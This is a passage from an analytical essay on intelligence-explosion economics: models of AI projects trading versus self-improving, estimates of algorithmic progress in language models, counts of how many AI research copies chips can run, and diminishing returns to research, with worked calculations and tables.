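dH/dt = c × I × (1 − A)

Here b is the amount of software that a unit of effort produces, and c is the amount of hardware that the earnings from a unit of effort will buy. Intelligence grows fastest when A = α ÷ (α + β). If software and hardware matter equally, the project should spend half its effort on its own algorithms and half on earning money.

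Hall assumed that software and hardware progress were roughly equal, so half is a reasonable estimate from his numbers too. His accountant put all its effort into trade because he assumed it could buy everything it needed. If an essential input can't be bought, the best plan is to combine trade with self-improvement.

Hoffman found that the split stays the same when hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work becomes more valuable. His derivation holds prices constant over each short step, so this result is approximate, but the approximation is good if the project grows much faster than prices change. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether α + β is above or below 1, just as it depends on the exponent p in the simplest model of acceleration. Trade therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in this model.

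He also let projects borrow. If software and hardware matter equally, and outside money buys as much hardware as the project could have earned by working full time, the project should stop earning and put all its own effort into software. Any further money goes into hardware, which shifts the overall mix towards hardware. Hall's ceiling of a 10% profit margin no longer applies, since a project with patient investors can reinvest more than it earns.

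The model contains only one project, so any conclusions about competition come from the premise about secrecy. If every developer shares or licenses its methods, anyone with enough money can assemble an AI as good as the best, and a single winner is unlikely. If the leading project keeps its methods to itself, its rivals can fall behind even if they buy the same chips. Hoffman thought a project that devoted most of its effort to private improvements would come to resemble the self-improving AI that Hall had dismissed.

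How long such a lead lasts was also a central issue between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In November 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. When information leaks, the others copy the best. Legal barriers to sharing can widen the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson was not sure what Yudkowsky meant, and did not see why AIs should build on their earlier wins any better than human teams with good tools.

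### What AI laboratories buy, sell and keep

Laboratories have followed Hall's advice about hardware, and none has tried to build the whole supply chain alone. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although Google sells competing AI models. OpenAI announced in the same month that it would design its own chips in partnership with the chip company Broadcom. Google comes closest to self-sufficiency, since it designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, but it relies on other companies to manufacture the chips.

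They have also found the sort of business Hall had in mind. They sell their models' work, by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and the same models do accounts, write programs and answer customers' letters. But profits have not limited their investment, because investors have paid for much of the computing. Hoffman allowed for this by letting projects borrow.

Hall's picture fails for software. Customers can query a leading commercial model but cannot download its weights or read how its developers trained it. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The best models may not be on the market at all. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and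 said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Information about the speed of research is also partly private, and METR based its 2026 assessment of Anthropic on data from inside the company.

The laboratories therefore resemble UberTool in that they keep their main improvements and use them on their own work. Unlike UberTool, they have millions of customers, who pay for the computing and whose use of the products shows the developers what to fix. A laboratory that sells access to a model while hiding its methods gets a good deal of both secrecy and the many small insights of a large community of users, although Hanson assumed that a company had to choose between them.

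Hall's other doubtful premise is that the AI is alone. His accountant could not affect the progress of the field because it was one researcher among 30,000. A laboratory runs many copies of its models at once, alongside its human staff, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the loop as a chain in which one AI system helps to create the next. No single AI has to support itself or choose between accounting and research, because its owners choose for thousands of copies and can assign some to serve customers and others to work on the next model.

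The break-even calculation still applies to a laboratory, as it does to a lone AI. A laboratory that did a tenth of the world's AI research would be foolish to cut itself off from the other nine-tenths if it could get them. It can use what others publish while withholding its own work. If all competitors withhold their best work, each can learn less from the others, so it makes sense for each to do a larger share of its research in-house.

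However, secrets leak, as Hanson expected. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results comparable to o1's. DeepSeek published the weights and an account of its training method, so anyone could use them.

The value of a four-month lead depends on the pace of research. If software improves at Hall's rate of 0.6 a year, a developer four months ahead of its rivals has software e^(0.6 ÷ 3) = 1.22 times as good as theirs, and a rival could make up the difference by buying 22% more chips. If software improved ten times as fast, the leader's software would be more than seven times as good, and few rivals could afford enough chips to catch up.

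## How fast research improves AI, from cognitive science to algorithms

Hall had no measurement of how fast people were coming to understand intelligence, so in his Foresight Institute essay he used the rate of Moore's law instead. When discussing the copies, he also used that rate for how fast better programs increase the amount of thinking a given computer can do.

Progress in cognitive science and progress in algorithms are different quantities, and either can improve without the other. A theory of human memory, for example, can become more accurate for decades without making any program faster. Progress in cognitive science also lacks a unit of measurement. Engineers can count transistors, but nobody can say what it would mean for a theory of attention to be 1.8 times as good as it was last year.

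### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the science of the mind does not advance nearly that fast. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", was a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises the three ways they saw to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would take much longer than Kurzweil allowed. Even a perfect brain scan, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave.

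Allen and Greaves called the underlying problem the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Breakthroughs come irregularly and often make researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. In passages quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody can create the software for a singularity without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. If they were right, Hall's growth rate would fall as the field advanced.

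Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he was mocking. He also objected, more substantially, that there is less to understand about the brain than Allen and Greaves supposed. They had stressed, in a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer's transistors are identical. Kurzweil replied that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, only part of which describes the brain, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns.

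He also gave an example of fast progress in software. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000, equivalent to growth rates of 0.46 and 0.71 a year.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. A short genome can still build a brain that is very hard to understand, and the planning problem had an exact mathematical definition, which "be intelligent" lacks. But the complexity brake was also hard to test. AI Impacts pointed out that even if progress is slow and there is far to go, we can't estimate a date without some measure of both the speed of progress and the distance left.

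### Training instead of theory

Within a year of this exchange, AI advanced by a method that made much of the debate irrelevant. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had no detailed theory of how people recognise a dog. They chose the network's general structure and trained it on more than a million labelled photographs, using an automatic procedure that adjusted its weights to reduce its errors.

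Language models start in much the same way. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of words, the network can write grammatical prose, answer questions about chemistry and produce working programs. Its developers still can't explain most of what the weights do. Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right about neuroscience but wrong to think that AI software required a scientific understanding of cognition first.

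In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers who built their ideas of how people think into their systems eventually lost to those who used general methods and more computing. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

The study of minds has contributed to AI. Artificial neurons go back to a 1943 model of the brain by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning network in the 1950s, was a psychologist. Another psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped to popularise the method still used to train nearly every network. AlexNet's layered design descends from experiments on the visual system of cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets rewards for success, owes a good deal to research on how animals learn, and developers now use it to train models to reason.

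Most of these debts date from the 1980s or earlier. They help to explain why neural networks exist, but they explain much less about why the networks of 2026 are so much better than those of 2016. Research on training methods and data explains more of that improvement. Hall counted people in fields related to cognitive science, which presumably included many AI researchers, so the fairest test of his premise is how fast AI researchers' methods have improved.

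### Measuring algorithmic progress

Progress in training methods, unlike progress in theories, has a unit of measurement. Researchers fix a score on some test and measure how much computing it takes to train a model that reaches it. They call any fall in that amount algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. Because the hardware is the same, better methods must account for the reduction, which is about threefold a year, or a growth rate of 1.1.

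A better method also lets a developer do more with all 10,000 chips. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the actual amount of computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer with 10,000 chips and the methods of 2024 has as much effective compute as one with about 90,000 chips and the methods of 2022.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This means efficiency grew at a rate of ln 44 ÷ 7 = 0.54 a year, close to Hall's 0.6.

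Older evidence also made Hall's guess look reasonable. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered logic problems, board games, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She found that in many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Hall's guess that the two contributed equally is at the top of that range.

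Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems and found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The total reduction was about 22,000-fold. The study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is plainly untrue, and Parker Whitfill has argued that it could badly distort the estimate.

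The same Ho and a different team later tried another approach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%. The researchers then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

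To separate the effect of methods from that of computing, they assumed that C = k × ln F + b, where F is the computing used in training, k is the benefit of using more of it, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from Meta's LLaMA models, which came in several sizes with the same training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match one year's gain through computing alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much computing (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

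This sixfold yearly gain is a central estimate. It depends on the value of k, which differs between generations of LLaMA. The estimate is fourfold with the value for LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with the value for LLaMA 3.1. The full range is from no progress to a fiftyfold gain a year.

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing, and finds a median of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of sixtyfold. These figures are for catch-up progress, which can come from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a large one. Estimates usually leave out the computing used to train the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained on with 3% of the computing, according to *The least understood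 driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey by the same Ho for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Distillation reduces the computing needed for existing abilities, but it does less to produce new ones.

Ho's own best guess in the survey was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. He suggested that his estimates might change from one day to the next.

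### Where the gains came from

A tenfold yearly gain would make the methods of late 2024 about a million times as efficient as those of early 2019. Ho found this hard to believe, because leading models from those two dates don't look that different in design. One possible explanation is that much "algorithmic" progress is really better data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on material for particular skills.

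Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly by training small language models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Six years of better text cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Because the improvements overlapped, the newest recipe and text together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

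The experiment probably understates the value of better recipes to large laboratories. Patel and Han noted that much research on model design aims to prevent very large training runs from failing, which has no benefit in a small run. Large models may also gain less from filtered text, because they have the capacity to learn from unfiltered text too. Most of the collections drew on the same archive of the web, which developers can filter only a limited number of times.

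The other explanation is scale, since a method can save a little computing in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that is twice as efficient as its predecessor in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 1,000 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If developers keep making their runs larger, the measured gain will keep growing even without new inventions.

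Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by removing the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since its introduction in 2017, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

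If the comparison is extended to about 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of text, which also matters more in large runs, contributes a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

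Ho notes in his survey for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation has to cover five orders of magnitude to reach the scale at issue. He also thinks scale can't explain all of the progress, since models kept improving in the year before he wrote although the computing power used to train them hardly grew. Improvements in data probably explain that period better.

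Even so, the experiments reveal a problem with the measurement, because the result depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer who trains the same type of Transformer with more computing each year. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, because their efficiency is always twice that model's.

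### Faster progress since 2024

Estimates of algorithmic progress try to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. Another way to judge the pace of AI research is by how fast the best models have improved for any reason. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

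This matters for Hall's calculation because the index behaves like a logarithm. In the equation C = k × ln F + b, a steady number of points a year corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Doubling the number of points a year doubles the growth rate, which Hall assumed was constant.

The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability. For three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

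Epoch AI warned that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately worked on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up.

When Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it reported one 38% of the time on average, which is another reason for caution. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, also grew faster in 2024, but this may not be independent support. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two measures may share an error. People design tests with current models in mind, and the size of a point on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

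Later results suggest that progress sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI found that scores rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, against 6 for models that don't reason. One of those first models, o1-mini, scored 137. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That gain of 29 points, or between 14 and 15 a year, shows no clear further acceleration in the index up to September 2026, although METR has since found faster progress inside Anthropic.

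### Software against hardware

The table sets Hall's assumption that software improves as fast as hardware beside a range of estimates.

| Source | What became cheaper | Yearly multiple | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's assumption | Running an AI researcher | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Patel and Han | Training small language models | 1.57 | 0.45 |
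| Gundlach and colleagues | Training language models, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Training language models | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training leading models | 6 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training, including later refinement | 10 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, median | Training a model to an existing level | 16 | 2.8 |

Estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a LessWrong post, puts the yearly gain at 2.5- to 3.5-fold on tests of word prediction and general knowledge, but at more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but one concerns the cost of training, another concerns the cost of use, and the third is a guess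 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Hall's formula requires the cost of running an AI, because in his model copies of the AI multiply as each becomes cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures something close to this. It finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and for cheaper hardware, the study attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, a growth rate of 1.1, which is nearly twice what Hall assumed.

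Hall's figure for hardware was too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which is a growth rate of 0.26 and a doubling time of more than two and a half years. The two errors largely cancel, since Hall's combined growth rate was 1.2, or 3.3-fold a year, and the newer figures give 1.1 + 0.26 = 1.36, or 3.9-fold.

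So the guess of parity with hardware was too low for software in recent language models, which improved at about four times the growth rate of actual hardware. But parity is ill-defined as a general law, because the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues compare ten years of Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, with algorithmic progress over a similar period. The hardware gain is 32-fold. Better algorithms may have contributed just 20-fold for models trained with only 10^16 operations, but more than 3,000-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023.

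This is a problem for Hall's thought experiment, in which the computing budget never grows. If the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys grows 1.3-fold a year, his copies would need ten years to get 14 times as much. The computing used for notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, fast enough to increase 14-fold in less than two years. If much of the measured progress in software depends on that growth, a research community funded by 30,000 fixed salaries would make less progress, and Hall's 0.6 might be more accurate for his imaginary researchers than for real ones.

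## How much research labour copies of an AI can supply

Hall's 30,000 copies ran on a fixed budget, so their number could grow only as computing became cheaper and programs became more efficient. A real developer can also buy more chips. Each new chip can run more copies of an existing model, so the supply of AI labour can grow far faster than the supply of human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Every new scientist needs some twenty years of education to learn the same material. Training a leading AI model takes months and a great deal of money, but its developer has to train it only once and can then run copies of it on as many chips as it can get.

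### Counting copies

Forecasters count copies by dividing the computing power available for running models by the amount one copy needs. They then adjust for working hours. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee who works 40. Some forecasters also adjust for speed, because a copy may finish in minutes what takes a person a day.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, applied this method to the whole world. They estimated the number of chips from the high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, expected to ship between 2025 and 2027. They multiplied this by the number of agents, or continuously running sessions of a model, that each chip can run. Agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same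 chips could run 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion employees. Li and Bye warn that these figures measure only working hours, and that the quality of the agents' work varies.

Running many copies of an AI together lowers the cost of each. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies, so running one copy costs nearly as much as running a hundred. If the copies' requests are short, the rack's total output stops rising at about 870 copies. Beyond that, each extra copy slows the others, and the owner has to choose between many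 slow copies and fewer fast ones.

### A worked example for 2026

Suppose a developer has 10,000 of these racks, which is roughly the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that computing power at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI split its computing about equally between serving customers and research, but the research half included training runs and experiments. So suppose the developer uses a tenth of its racks, or 1,000, to run AI researchers.

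On short requests, a rack running Kimi K2.6 writes about 400,000 tokens a second. Agents have to keep much more material in view, such as a long program and the results of earlier attempts. When Epoch AI raised the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 written, its estimate of the output of all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips fell from 20 billion tokens a second to 6 billion. The same proportional fall would leave 120,000 a second for each rack. Suppose too that each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumed users would accept. Then:

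1,000 racks × 120,000 = 120 million tokens a second

120 million ÷ 35 = 3.4 million copies at once

3.4 million × 4.2 = 14 million full-time workers

Hall's community would have taken about five years to grow that large. But the inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in one of them causes a tenfold error in the answer. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Full-time workers |
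|---|---|
| None | 14 million |
| AI researchers get 1% of the computing, not 10% | 1.4 million |
| The model needs ten times as much computing per token | 1.4 million |
| Each copy works with 128,000 tokens of input, not 25,000 | 1.2 million |
| One worker is worth 100 tokens a minute, whatever the hours | 72 million |

If AI researchers got 1% of the computing, used the more demanding model and worked with the longer inputs, there would be 12,000 of them, fewer than half of Hall's 30,000. Assuming the more demanding model is realistic, because the best models cost much more to run than Kimi K2.6. Li and Bye's totals for cheap and leading models differ by a factor of 11 to 57. Dividing the unchanged example's total by those factors gives between 250,000 and 1.3 million workers.

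### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

The table's last row uses an assumption from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, made counts of this kind famous. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he projected that AI could do the work of AI researchers by the end of 2027, and that there would be enough chips to run perhaps 100 million human equivalents. He reached this number by assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and that the cost per token of running a leading model would stay about the same. He expected the copies to work at 10 or even 100 times human speed soon afterwards, and compared them with the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory.

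Aschenbrenner thought a millionfold increase in research effort might make algorithmic progress only ten times faster. He named limited computing power for experiments as the most important reason the speedup would not be larger.

The chips needed to run the 100 million AI researchers in Aschenbrenner's projection arrived earlier than he projected. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute each, those researchers would produce about 170 million tokens a second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have produced at least 500 million a second with Kimi K2.6, even with very long inputs, which is enough for 300 million researchers at the same rate. They clearly did not supply nearly that much research, so the weak part of his projection is how it converts tokens into researchers. An AI may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an experienced researcher reaches at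 a glance, or write in a minute a program that would take her all afternoon.

Aschenbrenner also passed on an objection from his friend James Bradbury, perhaps the most compelling he had heard. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading laboratories' progress, which casts doubt on how much more research labour would speed it up. Part of the explanation may be that academics can't see the laboratories' unpublished methods, as AI copies inside a laboratory could. But academics also have few chips for experiments, and millions of copies sharing one laboratory's chips would have very few each.

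### Growing 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse focused more on how fast AI labour grows than on how much of it there is. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. They multiplied these trends to conclude that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, 600 times the 4% for human researchers, which they summarised as "more than 500x".

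That ratio is correct but depends on measuring growth in yearly percentages. In continuous growth rates, AI labour grows at ln 25 = 3.2 a year and human labour at 0.039, which still makes AI's rate about 80 times as high. If AI did one ten-thousandth as much research as people do, and both trends continued, AI would be doing more research than people within three years.

They thought 25-fold might be too low, for two reasons. Developers improve models further after the main stage of training, for example by teaching them to use tools, and including a rough estimate of those gains would raise the figure to 75-fold. Developers can also use better methods to run smarter copies instead of more of them, and in some fields an exceptional researcher is worth hundreds of ordinary ones.

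A stronger reason to think the figure is too high is that the tenfold trend rests largely on falling prices. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04. But part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition, neither of which lets a given chip run more copies. If efficiency instead grew threefold a year, the gain that *The Price of Progress* attributed to better algorithms, the number of copies would grow 7.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued for tenfold on the grounds that doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, but they described this relationship as very rough.

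*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses several objections to its argument. Making models larger may bring smaller gains than before, and good scores on short, well-defined tests don't show that a model can carry out months of research. The growth in computing used for training is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024. The paper argues that the gap is so large that even big errors would not close it. In its conservative scenario, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and computing doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total. That is still faster than the 3.3-fold growth that Hall called an upper bound.

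Hardware growth has recently been faster than they assumed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the estimate, which Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the speed of arithmetic. Memory and communication matter a great deal for agents because, for every token, the chips have to read back a record of everything the agent has in view, which newer chips do much faster. Li expects growth to slow, and its pace also depends on growth in chip sales.

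If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year alongside this growth in hardware, the number of agents of a given ability would grow about 14-fold a year, a growth rate of 2.6, which is more than twice Hall's 1.2. Hardware growth alone, at 4.6-fold a year, would make up for a tenfold error in the worked example in about 18 months. Even a large error in the estimated number of agents may therefore shift a forecast by only a year or two.

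AI researchers compete with paying customers for chips, so the new capacity may not go to research. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year. Some laboratories are nevertheless giving their own staff much more capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the latest data. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the supply of chips would soon limit it.

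### Why "human equivalent" is a poor unit

Hall could reasonably use human equivalents as a unit because he imagined an AI exactly as capable as one human researcher. Real AI systems have a very different mix of strengths from human researchers. They write code extremely quickly, but tests of their research judgement have given mixed results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to make an equal contribution. The definition is sensible, but nobody can work out that number from a count of chips. The measure can also mislead when an AI does only one thing. They note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, a task that in some ways would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. By that measure AlphaFold is comparable to a large part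 of the world's roughly ten million researchers, even though it can't plan an experiment or write a paper.

Even for a more general AI, the value of a copy depends on who else is working. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people who divide their time equally between programming and deciding what to try, and every project needs equal amounts of both. An AI programs 100 times as fast as a person but takes ten times as long to make equally good decisions. One copy can do all the programming, so the people can spend all their time on decisions. The laboratory then completes twice as many projects, which means the copy adds as much as 100 more researchers would. A second copy has almost no programming left to do, so it spends nearly all its time on decisions and adds about one-fifth as much as an original researcher.

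Each copy working without people would also do a fifth of a human researcher's work, even before copies start to duplicate one another's work. A million copies would do the work of 200,000 people. Making them ten times faster at programming would add almost nothing, because programming already takes only a thousandth of their time. If they instead made decisions as quickly as people do, the million copies would do the work of nearly 2 million people.

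## Diminishing returns to research effort

Hall's constant growth rate holds only if discoveries get harder to find exactly as fast as the number of researchers grows. Discoveries seem to get harder to find in most fields, and the best-known example is Moore's law.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of people working on it. It fell in every industry, product and group of firms they looked at, including by about 6.8% a year for chips, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

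The 18-fold increase in research effort built up between 1971 and 2014, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, questioned the word "harder" for this reason. By its figures, the number of researchers rose 25-fold while chips became 32 million times as dense.

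Whether 14% is a lot depends on how much chip designers benefit from denser chips. These chips helped human engineers a little, but if the engineers were programs, a chip twice as powerful could run twice as many of them, or run them twice as fast.

### Chip designers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had only had computers from 1998, the next doubling would have taken perhaps 19 months instead of 18, and that computers from 2018 would have saved them about a month. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together. In either case, he thought better chips did little to speed up chip design.

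*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how quickly computing speed would grow if chip engineers, and everybody else in the economy, were software running on the chips they made. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months, as it does for human engineers. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

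This repeats Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings, but Yudkowsky added an argument for it. Moore's law could be exponential in calendar years or in the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. The historical data fit both equally well, because human brains have run at the same speed throughout. Yudkowsky found the second far more believable, since engineers are the ones who improve chips.

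Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his charts continued Moore's law at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, as they would also have to for Hall's growth rate to stay constant.

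Yudkowsky did not believe in the 36 months as a quantitative estimate, and one flaw is easy to correct. He assumed that a fixed number of engineers had kept up Moore's law, but the number rose 18-fold. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, the doublings take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9, and so on, and computing power becomes infinite after 42 months instead of 36. The decline in productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured would therefore barely delay the explosion by itself. A more serious problem is that improving chips takes factories and measurements as well as thought, which Yudkowsky dealt with by assuming that his engineers had equally fast robots.

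### The standard model

Most recent work on this question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of the authors of the study on chips, published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets out of each unit of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The duplication exponent, λ, is below 1 if researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The idea-difficulty exponent, β, expresses how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers improve software at half the rate once it is four times as good.

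While people do the research, L has nothing to do with A, and progress slows down unless laboratories keep hiring. Once AI does all of it, research labour is computing power times the quality of the software, or L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

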